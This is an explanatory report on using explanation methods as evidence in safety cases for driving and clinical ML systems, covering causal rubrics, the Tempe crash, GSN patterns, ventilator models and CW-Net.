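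*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, applies beyond road vehicles. It sets out six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, and each contributes part of the safety case. Much of the work is turning a requirement for the vehicle into something testable. In one example, the vehicle must identify pedestrians near a crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

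Data requirements have to cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate balance with a model for detecting acute kidney failure. Its reported accuracy was very high, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male, so the score was weak evidence of how well it would work for women.

AMLAS always calls for performance and robustness requirements, but it treats interpretability as a "soft constraint". Interpretability counts as a safety requirement only if the developers can link it clearly to a safety outcome. For example, a marker that helps the safety driver brake in time has such a link, but a heatmap that nobody uses for decisions does not, even if it is faithful.

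### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Priyadershi and colleagues argue that the chain in ISO/PAS 8800 calls for causal evidence, which most explanation methods cannot supply. They rely on a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates three kinds of question:

- Association: how often do near-collisions happen in scenes with low sun?
- Intervention: how often would they happen if somebody could make the sun low in every scene and leave the rest alone?
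- Counterfactual: in this particular scene, would the near-collision have happened without the low sun?

The first two questions can have different answers. Suppose a fleet logs 100,000 scenes, 10,000 of them from rush hour. Near-collisions happen in 6 of every 1,000 rush-hour scenes and 1 of every 1,000 others, whether or not the sun is low. The sun is low in 6,000 of the rush-hour scenes and 9,000 of the others.

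The low-sun scenes then contain 36 + 9 = 45 near-collisions, or 3.0 per 1,000. The remaining 85,000 scenes contain 24 + 81 = 105, or about 1.2 per 1,000. Low sun looks more than twice as dangerous, although it has no effect at all. Pearl writes an intervention as "do". To calculate it here, the assessor takes the rate with low sun at each time of day and weights it by how common that time of day is:

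P(near-collision | do(low sun)) = 0.1 × 0.006 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0015

This is 1.5 per 1,000, and the same calculation without low sun also gives 1.5. More logs would not bring the 3.0 down to 1.5, because the difference comes from rush hour. The assessor has to know or assume that time of day affects both the sun and the traffic.

A structural causal model makes such assumptions explicit. It is a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, with an equation for how each variable depends on its causes. To work out the effects of an intervention, the analyst sets a variable to a chosen value, deletes the arrows leading into it, and recalculates everything downstream. For a counterfactual, the analyst must first infer the background conditions of the actual scene, then hold them fixed while following the same steps.

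Before the 0.72 alarm, the vehicle ahead had braked, which changed both closing speed and the gap. A causal graph shows this with arrows from the braking to closing speed and the gap, and from those two to the alarm. The alarm's Shapley values score closing speed, the gap and glare separately. Even more accurate scores would not show these causal links, and they would leave out the braking because it is not one of the predictor's inputs.

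Priyadershi and colleagues also place SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, on the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy. This placement is less certain, because the version of SHAP that fills in unknown inputs from any reference scene intervenes on the predictor, although not on the road. The missing arrows are a better objection to SHAP.

### The rubric

Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria from passages in ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS that require explanatory evidence. They then scored six classes of explanation method against each criterion. Two of the classes are causal methods, namely structural causal models and causal tracing, which follows a failure back along causal links. The other four are SHAP, Grad-CAM heatmaps, counterfactual explanations and written reasoning traces.

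A method satisfies a criterion (2 points), partly satisfies it (1 point) or fails it (0 points). The score depends only on whether that type of output could contain what the criterion requires, however well or badly somebody implements it. One criterion, for example, asks for a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. A causal graph satisfies it because its arrows have a direction. A counterfactual explanation partly satisfies it, since it implies one path at a time, and SHAP fails. The totals were:

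| Method | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For each stage, the gap between causal and other methods is

Δ = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (2 × number of criteria)

Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at a stage if they outscore the best non-causal method by at least 30% of the maximum score. Hazard identification has four criteria and a maximum score of 8. The structural causal model scores 8 and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3. The gap is (8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%, so causal methods count as necessary at this stage.

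| Stage | What the criteria cover | Best causal | Best non-causal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Directed chain, size of effect, control for confounding, list of triggering conditions | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | +62.5% |
| Safety requirements | Two criteria | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Data management | Gaps in the data, representativeness, tracing data requirements to triggering conditions | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | +50% |
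| Model development | One criterion | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −50% |
| Verification | Two criteria | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Runtime monitoring | Speed, detecting anomalies, continuous updating | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Incident investigation | Locating the fault, root cause or symptom, known or unknown trigger, updating the safety case | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | +50% |

Under this scoring, causal methods are necessary at three of the seven stages and have no advantage at the other four. The same three stages qualify at any threshold up to 50%. They still qualify if any single score changes by one step, with gaps of at least 50% for hazard identification, 37.5% for incident investigation and 33% for data management.

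Priyadershi and colleagues checked two surveys of current explanation methods for driving, one of which covers 84 papers. They found that SHAP, Grad-CAM and similar methods dominated, and that structural causal models did not appear at any stage.

A method can do well on this rubric and still be useless, because a causal graph with every arrow wrong would score as highly as a correct one. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that the right type of output is necessary but not sufficient, and they ran a pilot to see what a real graph would contain.

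### What the pilot found

The pilot used 1,996 real driving clips and one Nvidia model that produces a written trace and a path. Each clip had a clean version and 39 disturbed ones, for a total of 79,840 records. The clips were disturbed in seven ways: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, rain, motion blur and a blocked sensor. Priyadershi and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten random splits of the clips and tested three of the six methods.

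Each method gave the type of output the rubric predicted. SHAP returned a ranked list, the causal model returned a graph with about seven arrows, and the written traces named possible causes in words. Priyadershi and colleagues call this a sanity check, since they had predicted the types from descriptions of the methods. The content of the outputs is more informative, and much of it was unfavorable to causal methods.

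At the main statistical threshold, the graph connected only brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the vehicle's path. The other four disturbances were absent from the graph in every split. A looser threshold added fog, but rain, motion blur and the blocked sensor were missing even at the loosest threshold. Simply comparing each disturbed clip with its clean version showed an effect for all seven. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the misses to the statistical test used to build the graph, which performed poorly with small effects and sparse data.

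The researchers describe the before-and-after comparison as correlational, but they added each disturbance themselves and left the rest of the clip unchanged, so it is an experiment and answers an intervention question directly. The result is therefore evidence against learning a causal graph from records when somebody could run the experiment instead. The rubric has no separate class for changing an input and rerunning the model, although assessors can often do this.

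Results for root-cause diagnosis were worse. Priyadershi and colleagues tested whether a learned method could identify a disturbance from its downstream effects. It was right 30.4% of the time, while always naming the most common answer would have been right 30.8% of the time. Crash investigators face the same task of finding a cause from its effects. The rubric requires causal methods for such investigations, but these methods have not yet been shown to be capable of the task.

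The non-causal methods also had problems. The SHAP scores came from a separate model that predicted how far the path would deviate but explained only about 12% of the variation. SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of cases where the path changed but the written trace did not. Among the quarter of disturbed records with the largest deviations, the trace changed in 48.4% and gave no warning in the rest.

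All three methods failed on one case, in which the vehicle was approaching a stop signal slowly in an artificially brightened clip. Its path deviated by more than twice the threshold for the worst quarter. SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The method that looked for anomalies in the causal graph identified a symptom instead of the cause. The written trace had not changed, but this was guaranteed because Priyadershi and colleagues had picked the case from a group defined by unchanged traces.

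### How much depends on reading "causal" in Pearl's sense

Priyadershi and colleagues wrote the criteria and did the scoring themselves. They plan to have two or three outside raters score without seeing each other's answers, and they promise to downgrade any verdict the raters dispute. Until then, the 62.5% reflects only one team's judgment.

All four authors work for Nvidia, and they state that the rubric does not depend on any of the company's products. The results don't obviously favour Nvidia either, since the written traces they scored are a feature of the company's own driving model and satisfied only three criteria.

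A bigger problem is that "causal" has more than one meaning. When a standard asks for an analysis of causes and effects, Priyadershi and colleagues take it to mean interventions and counterfactuals as Pearl defines them. An engineer could take it to mean a well-reasoned account of how one thing leads to another. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less, and that five of their 19 criteria formalise what a clause implies instead of following its wording.

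The robustness check changes only one score at a time, but a different reading would change several together. If the best non-causal method gained one point on each of two criteria, the gap would fall to 17% for data management and 25% for incident investigation, both below the threshold. For hazard identification, it would take three such changes to bring the gap below the threshold, to 25%.

The documents partly support each reading. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques, but listing a technique does not make it a requirement. An August 2024 ISO draft uses the term "causal scenarios" for a step in a hazard analysis that engineers normally do by reasoning, without fitting a graph to data. The draft also lists saliency maps among its safety measures for training. AMLAS includes a chain from a model's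 failure to a hazard, but the chain is a simple diagram of events, and Hawkins and colleagues expect the wider safety process to provide it.

An assessor seems to need the chain, but it may not have to come from a fitted causal model. Engineers could draw the chain for the invented vehicle and test each link. The developer's rerun with glare set to zero stopped most of the suspect false alarms, which already supports the link from glare to alarm. Engineers could use a simulator to test whether a false alarm makes the planner brake hard, and whether a car following at a normal distance could then stop in time. SHAP would not supply any causal links, but it did point to glare as the place to start.

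Priyadershi and colleagues agree that non-causal methods can screen for possible triggers and help investigators decide what to examine first, especially when the available causal model is weak. They object only to using a ranking as the main evidence of cause and effect.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds before the collision from the vehicle's logs.

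| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Drove on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | Drove on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | Drove on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between not moving and along the next lane | Drove on |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | Drove on |
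| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the vehicle's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Detected an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph. The NTSB gives three reasons why the system never predicted the woman's path. It did not classify her as a pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been each time it changed its classification, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

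The braking rules made things worse. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the one-second delay was meant to prevent needless braking in false alarms. If a crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the vehicle slowed gradually instead of braking as hard as possible. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

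The logs are detailed enough to estimate roughly, without any explanation method, what would have happened if the vehicle had braked without the delay. Suppose it had started braking as hard as its limits allowed 1.2 seconds before impact. Its deceleration could rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. If that limit had been 20, the value Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

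The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, because she had been looking down towards her phone. It also listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. An explanation of a learned model could not have revealed any of these failures.

By the rubric's criteria for investigations, NTSB did well without using any of the six methods. It located the fault in path prediction and braking. It could also establish that the trigger was already known, since Uber trained its safety drivers to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. However, the logs record that the classification kept changing but not why, and NTSB offers no explanation beyond noting that identifying objects is difficult for any automated system.

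An explanation method could have helped from that point on. Attribution scores for the sensor data, calculated at each switch, might have pointed to the bicycle at the woman's side. Investigators could then have removed the bicycle from the recorded data and rerun the classifier to see whether it settled on "pedestrian". If it did, they would also have wanted to know how often the same problem occurred with other people pushing bicycles. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, so its recordings may well have included such people.

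Reruns could also have separated NTSB's three reasons. Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, and reported that it recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking with more than 4 seconds left. But according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, that version included all the fixes to path prediction and braking, as well as other changes. That rerun therefore cannot show which of them mattered. Testing every combination of the fixes to recognition, tracking history and crossing paths would take eight runs. These would show which fixes were enough by themselves and which were necessary.

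Lars Kunze of the Oxford Robotics Institute discusses the same crash on a University of York project page. He suggests that explanations could serve as evidence in an investigation if they listed what a vehicle had observed and the road rules it had acted on. Uber's logs already contained many of the observations, because separate parts of the system detected objects, classified them and predicted their paths, each leaving a readable record. A model that plans a path directly from camera images may have no entry such as "bicycle, not moving". Its written trace might mention a bicycle but may have had little influence on the path. Investigators would need the original images and the exact version of the model so that they could change the scene, run the model again and find out what did influence the path.

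## Safety assessors: arguing in a safety case that the explanations are good enough

A faithful explanation of the right kind can still fail if it reaches the wrong person, arrives too late or is unreadable. In a safety case, developers therefore have to argue that their explanations will work where people use them, and support each step of the argument with evidence. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable outline for this argument.

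### The pattern, claim by claim

Ward and Habli draw their argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common way to diagram safety cases. A "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" explains how smaller claims support a larger one, a "context" gives the conditions under which a claim holds, and a "solution" points to evidence. The top goal is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Anyone using the pattern has to specify the model, the kind of interpretability and the context. The top goal then rests on five claims:

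- Right method: the explanation is of the type the audience needs, such as a local explanation for a single alarm, and is faithful enough for the purpose.
- Right time: it arrives when the audience needs it. A diagnostic system may have to explain every diagnosis, but an autonomous vehicle may only have to explain incidents.
- Right setting: the audience can get the explanation where they work. It is no use to a doctor if only the engineers can produce it.
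- Right audience: it goes to the people the top goal is about.
- Right format: those people can understand it and find it relevant.

To support the claims about method and format, Ward and Habli call for evidence that explanations are faithful, relevant and satisfying to their audience. They say less about evidence for the other claims, but logs and trials can often provide it.

Ward and Habli's worked example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians work in the same two steps, so they can follow the system's logic. Ward and Habli call this explanation faithful by definition, but that is true only of the division into steps. A clinician can check the map against the scan but can't see how the second network got from a correct map to its diagnosis.

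Ward and Habli also warn that even highly faithful explanations can mislead, for example because several very different explanations may be equally faithful.

A completed GSN diagram is weak evidence by itself. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that GSN gives little guidance on whether evidence is good enough, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram after making the decision. Ward and Habli left trying out the pattern with practitioners to future work.

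### Filling in the pattern for the crash predictor

The developer, assessor and safety driver need separate arguments because they need different explanations. The table covers the safety driver, who sees a box around a vehicle on the windscreen display and hears a tone. All the results are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Right method: type | The driver needs to know which road user set off the alarm, and the box marks one | Yes |
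| Right method: faithfulness | In 998 of 1,000 recorded alarms, the box was on the vehicle whose speed and gap the predictor had used | Yes |
| Right time | Logs show that the box and the tone start together | Yes |
| Right setting | On a test track in low sun, drivers could see the box in 61 of 100 alarms | No |
| Right audience | Only drivers who have finished the training take the seat | Yes |
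| Right format | In a simulator, drivers braked within 1.5 seconds in 96% of genuine alarms, and braked needlessly less often than with the tone alone | Yes |

The claim about setting fails because sunlight washes out the display. This could not show up in the simulator, which has no real sun. The top goal is met only if every claim holds, so good results on the other claims cannot make up for this failure. Glare from low sun also sets off false alarms, so the driver loses sight of the box just when they most need help judging an alarm.

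The developers could fit a brighter display and repeat the track test. They could also limit the top goal to driving without low sun, but when the sun is low they would then need another safeguard or have to keep the vehicle off the road.

### Taking patients off a ventilator

Researchers at York give a more detailed example using the intensive-care model described earlier, which predicts whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Clinicians who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that the prediction is timely.

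The data come from MIMIC-III, an openly available database of intensive-care records. McDermid and colleagues set aside 229 admissions to tune their two neural networks and 231 to test them. The attributions came from DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity for a patient with its activity for a reference input. The two networks were about equally accurate, and both relied heavily on how alert the patient was, but only one gave noticeable weight to age and gender.

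McDermid and colleagues caution against concluding that the other network, a convolutional one, is less biased, because hiding characteristics such as gender from a model rarely removes the risk of bias and can even increase it. They see the chart as a way for regulators to find the right questions to ask.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) built a safety argument for the convolutional network in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. They first compared the network with simpler models. Its AUC was 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree.

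This result counts against Rudin's view that interpretable models usually do about as well on meaningful data. But the size of the gap may depend on how much effort goes into each model. Another neural network in the same comparison scored 0.784, below logistic regression. Both networks in McDermid and colleagues' comparison scored 0.93 to 0.94.

#### Patients whose extubation failed

Some patients in the records needed the tube again within 48 hours of its removal (extubation). Clinicians may have removed it too early, and training on these patients' records could lead the model to make the same mistake. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and one without. Overall accuracy hardly differed, so they picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. This patient needed to stay on the ventilator, and only the network trained without the failed extubations predicted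 this.

Jia and colleagues then used influence functions to find the training examples that most worsened the other network's prediction for this patient. Three of the worst 15 came from patients whose extubation had failed. Influential examples from such patients were more often harmful than helpful, so the researchers left these patients out of the training data.

The decision may be right, but this is weak evidence for it. Three out of 15 is 20%, which would be unremarkable if failed extubations made up a fifth of the training data. The network trained on failed extubations had also got this test patient wrong, so its training examples were likely to look harmful. Counting how often each network recommends removing the tube too early across all the test patients would be more convincing. The safety case would also need separate results for patients whose extubation failed, because they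 are the ones a premature recommendation could hurt.

#### Distance to a different prediction

Jia and colleagues used counterfactuals to measure robustness, on the reasoning that a model is harder to fool if its inputs have to change a lot before its prediction does. They suggest measuring the change as

d(x, x′) = √Σ(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the actual value of input i and xᵢ′ its value in the counterfactual. The inputs need a common scale first, or heart rate would count for more than oxygen simply because its numbers are larger. Averaging the distances over many patients would give a robustness score.

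They illustrated the idea with a 78-year-old woman. The model's output for her was 0.93, and anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. A search found three altered versions of her record, which changed five, nine and five of the 25 inputs and lowered the output to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36 respectively. In all three, she had passed a test of breathing unaided, the ventilator was in a different mode, and one pressure setting was 5 instead of 10.

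Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five inputs have to change. They take this as a sign of robustness for this patient, but say one patient is not enough to judge the model. Even for her, the search shows only that five changes are enough, not that four are too few. A safety claim needs a guaranteed minimum distance, which requires formal verification, a mathematical proof about the model. Counting inputs also gives a rise in breathing rate from 24 to 26 the same weight as passing the breathing test, and by this measure a model that ignored the patient entirely would be perfectly robust.

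#### The resulting safety argument

Jia and colleagues put these results into a GSN diagram under the claim that the model meets the safety requirement. This is a simplified version:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this argument | Left open |
| The choice of model weighs performance against explainability | AUC comparison | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential training examples | Needs more evidence |
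| The software is technically sound | None in this argument | Left open |
| The model performs well | AUC comparison | Supported |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Needs more evidence |
| The model relies on clinically valid factors | Attributions, published evidence and clinicians' opinions | Supported |

Even the supported claims have gaps. The AUC comparison shows the network is better than the alternatives, but not that it is good enough for patients. To show that, the argument would need a limit on how many tubes may come out too early.

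The claim about clinically valid factors rests on DeepLIFT scores averaged over the whole dataset. The top five inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. These agree with published evidence, and three of them also match items on a checklist for taking patients off ventilators. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. But if the average includes both positive and negative scores, an input that raises the output for some patients and lowers it for others can also score near zero.

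Jia and colleagues give reasons for choosing DeepLIFT, such as its ability to handle flat gradients, but do not test whether its scores are faithful to this network. Under Ward and Habli's pattern, that part of the argument is incomplete.

### What agreement with clinical knowledge can support

If the chart had put ethnicity at the top, clinicians would have had a strong reason to reject the model. A sensible chart is much weaker evidence in the model's favour, because it shows which inputs matter but not whether the model separates ready patients from unready ones at the right values. For example, oxygen could rank among the most important inputs even if the model judged a patient on 70% oxygen to be as ready as one on 40%.

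In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to using current explanation methods to support decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, on the developers' own data and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability. One of their arguments, which Jia and colleagues discuss, is that explanations describe what a model did without justifying it. A chart can show a clinician that oxygen counted towards one patient's readiness, but the clinician still has to decide whether it should have.

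Jia and colleagues accept this point and reply that it is the clinician's job to make that judgement. Their reply is convincing when the person judging is an assessor who has weeks to consult specialists. It is less convincing for a clinician on a busy ward, and not at all convincing for a safety driver who has half a second to decide.

The two sides disagree less about auditing. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can and should be used to find a system's flaws and biases. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety without other evidence, and that their own model would often need clinical trials before use.

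*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations against such criticism. One argument for explanations is that validation covers only the conditions tested. If a hospital replaces its ventilators, the high score for ventilator mode is a warning that earlier results may no longer hold. But the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* finds explanation methods unstable, limited in faithfulness and insufficiently validated in clinics. A safety case should therefore base its claims about performance on validation and trials, and use explanations to look for faults that those tests might miss.

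### Driving models that comment on their own actions

Safety cases for vision-language-action models have so far included little about explanations. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents part of a safety case for SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator, follows instructions and comments on the driving situation. The paper lists the commentary as one of SimLingo's five functions, but its two argument patterns cover only rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones, and it leaves explainability to future work.

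Ward and Habli's pattern shows what an argument for such commentary would need. A short sentence may well be the right format for a passenger, but the claim about method is harder to support. It also matters whether the commentary is meant to describe what the vehicle will do or explain why.

Manalu and colleagues provide evidence on both for other models. They found that AutoVLA's text describes its path well but has little influence on it. This would support a claim about what the vehicle will do, at least for direction, but not one about why. The text also described the path well in a second dataset, where the path ended on the stated side in 66 of 74 scenes.

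For Alpamayo-R1, even the descriptive claim fails. Its path matched the stated direction in only 59 of 121 scenes, and the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were 0.27 metres apart, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA in the first dataset. Chembu and colleagues gave another model, OpenREAD, contradictory reasons for acting. The reasons affected its path slightly, and only when it had no camera images. None of these tests covered SimLingo, so its assessors would need to run them on its commentary.

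### Rechecking explanations when the model changes

Evidence about an explanation applies to the version of the model that produced it. Jia and colleagues therefore say that developers should regenerate explanations whenever they update the model. This is harder when another company supplies the model. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that suppliers can update a model without notice, so the system's owner cannot count on keeping the version that assessors approved. They propose that developers give each safety case a version number and update the case after each round of design or testing.

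Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, measured how well old explanations work after a model is retrained. Ozechi retrained a fraud detector with 376 inputs as new transactions arrived. For each transaction, Ozechi replaced the five inputs that the old explanation ranked highest with typical values and recorded how far the retrained detector's score moved. The score moved 72% to 77% as far as it did with the top five inputs from a fresh explanation, and about 14 to 16 times as far as with five random inputs. The old explanations were therefore out of date but still identified inputs that influenced the score.

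The gap between old and fresh explanations did not widen over the four periods Ozechi tested, even though the data kept changing. Some of the gap may therefore come from retraining itself, since this kind of detector is built partly at random. Comparing two detectors trained on the same data would show how much. Explanations of a detector that Ozechi never retrained also became 9.1% less faithful between the first and last periods. The detector's ranking of inputs stayed broadly similar from one period to the next, so a similar ranking does not show that an explanation is still as faithful. The study covers one dataset, one kind of detector and one explanation method, so the percentages may not apply to a crash predictor.

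Other work directly compares the explanations of successive versions. *Delta-Audit* (2025) presents one such method and cites research arguing that a shift in explanations can be a more sensitive sign of changed behaviour than a shift in inputs or outputs. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a score that is close to 1 when attributions change little between versions and lower when they change a lot.

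A high stability score is not always desirable, however. Suppose the developers of the crash predictor retrain it to correct its reliance on glare, and the Shapley value for glare in the 0.72 scene falls from 0.113 to 0.03. The score would drop even though the repair appears to have worked. It would have been higher if the value had stayed at 0.113, but the repair might then have failed. A low score should prompt the developers to find out what changed, but it should not automatically rule out the update.

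After each retraining, the developers of the crash predictor would need to:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same scenes and account for every large difference in their explanations.
2. Repeat the assessor's glare test on new scenes.
3. Repeat the simulator test if the share of false alarms has changed. The box may look the same, but drivers may respond differently if more of the alarms are false.
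4. Add the results and the version number to the safety case before the new version goes on the road.

Explanations from everyday driving can also show that the safety case needs review between model updates. McDermid and colleagues suggest using the critical predictions a system makes in operation to revise the assumptions behind its approval. If glare became the largest contributor to far more alarms than before approval, the assessor would have reason to reopen the case for driving in low sun, even though nobody had changed the model.

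## Human supervisors: testing whether explanations help them anticipate the system

An explanation helps a safety driver if it lets the driver predict more accurately, in the time available, what the vehicle will do, especially when it is about to fail. A driver who expects a failure can slow down or take over before it happens. The driver bases these predictions on a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and why. A wrong mental model can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, a driver who believes that the planner brakes for cyclists, when only a backup system does, will still see the vehicle stop.

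### A test of prediction

A team can test for better prediction in five steps:

1. Choose the scenes. In half of them the vehicle should do something that most people in a pilot group did not expect. The other half should be ordinary, so that nobody can score well by always predicting trouble.
2. Play each scene up to the moment before the vehicle acts. Ask what it will do and why, with the same time limit as on the road.
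3. Show what happened, together with the explanation. A control group sees the same ending with a neutral message, such as "automated driving is on", in the same place and for the same time.
4. Ask for predictions again, using new scenes with the same causes. If the scenes were the same, people could simply remember the ending.
5. Compare how much the two groups improved.

The control group matters because people also learn from watching the vehicle. In these invented results, the figures are the share of correct predictions:

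| Scenes | Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle about to fail | Explanation | 35% | 65% | +30 |
| Vehicle about to fail | Neutral message | 36% | 47% | +11 |
| Ordinary | Explanation | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Ordinary | Neutral message | 84% | 85% | +1 |

The explanation improved predictions of failure by 30 − 11 = 19 percentage points but worsened predictions in ordinary scenes by 6. If one scene in 100 on the road ends in failure, overall accuracy changes by 0.01 × 19 − 0.99 × 6 ≈ −5.8 points. Drivers would be wrong more often than before, mostly because they expected failures that did not occur. The explanation may still be worthwhile if they respond by covering the brake pedal, but not if they brake hard.

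### How CW-Net works

CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) is a method for giving a safety driver explanations during the drive. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and a later version appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. The researchers, from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, tried the method on one of Motional's vehicles.

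The planner they wanted to explain is a neural network. It turns data from cameras and lidar (laser range sensors) into an internal summary of the surroundings, then turns the summary into a path. CW-Net adds a layer between the two steps:

scene → internal summary → concept scores → path

Each score stands for a concept that people can name, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The vehicle shows the driver these concepts as it chooses its path. The last stage acts only on these concepts, according to *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026). Tomov works at Motional and is one of the project's two senior researchers.

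CW-Net's concept layer learned to predict concept labels from a dataset of 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. CW-Net also learned to copy the original planner's decisions, so that adding the layer would not make the vehicle drive worse. Tomov puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1%. In the preprint's detailed results, two measures of error when starting from a standstill differ by slightly more, 1.1% to 1.3%.

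A good copy also reproduces the original's faults. The tests used an earlier, experimental planner with what Tomov calls notable gaps. This made surprising behaviour easy to find, which suits a test of prediction. But the tests don't show how much the display would help with a planner that rarely fails, when a driver might go weeks without learning anything from the display.

### Three cases on the road

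In one test, the vehicle repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The vehicle still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was none. Tomov describes this as a hallucination based on the planner's training data, and reports that the displayed explanation helped the team understand, predict and eventually fix the behaviour.

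Removing the cone was enough to disprove the driver's belief, without an explanation method. The display gave the driver another belief to replace it. Once the cone has gone, a driver who thinks the cone caused the stop will expect the vehicle to drive on, while a driver who has seen the display will expect it to stop again.

The second case was more dangerous. The vehicle consistently stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. The display gave no sign that it was, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis found that the planner's chosen path would have caused a collision, and that a separate emergency system had braked when the vehicle got too close. MIT News suggests that a driver who knows this could slow down or switch to manual driving sooner.

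A display of what the vehicle detects could have made the driver's mistake worse. Tomov reports that the vehicle as a whole detected the cyclist properly, but the planner did not base its decisions on that detection. A box around the cyclist on the display would have been accurate, but it would have encouraged the driver to trust the planner.

The third case, involving parked vehicles, is weaker evidence for CW-Net's main claim. In this case, Kenny and colleagues used a variant that ran alongside the planner, so the planner's decisions did not pass through the concepts. The explanation was therefore post-hoc and could have been wrong about the planner in the same ways as any other post-hoc explanation.

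These cases show that a trained driver can notice a live explanation and act on it, but not how often this happens. Kenny and colleagues did not record the driver's predictions before and after the explanations, and nobody drove through the same situations with a neutral display for comparison. The driver's caution around the cyclist is the best evidence because it is a change in behaviour, but the researchers' interest in the cyclist alone could have made a driver more careful.

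### The online study

The preprint also includes an online study with 120 participants, which measured how strongly they agreed with a wrong belief about why the vehicle behaved as it did. Agreement averaged 3.37 among those who saw CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who did not.

The gap is large, but giving up a wrong belief is easier than predicting what the vehicle will do next. Someone who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" has been told that the cone is not the reason, and can report this without being able to predict where the vehicle will stop next. Molaei and colleagues' quiz for passengers had a similar weakness.

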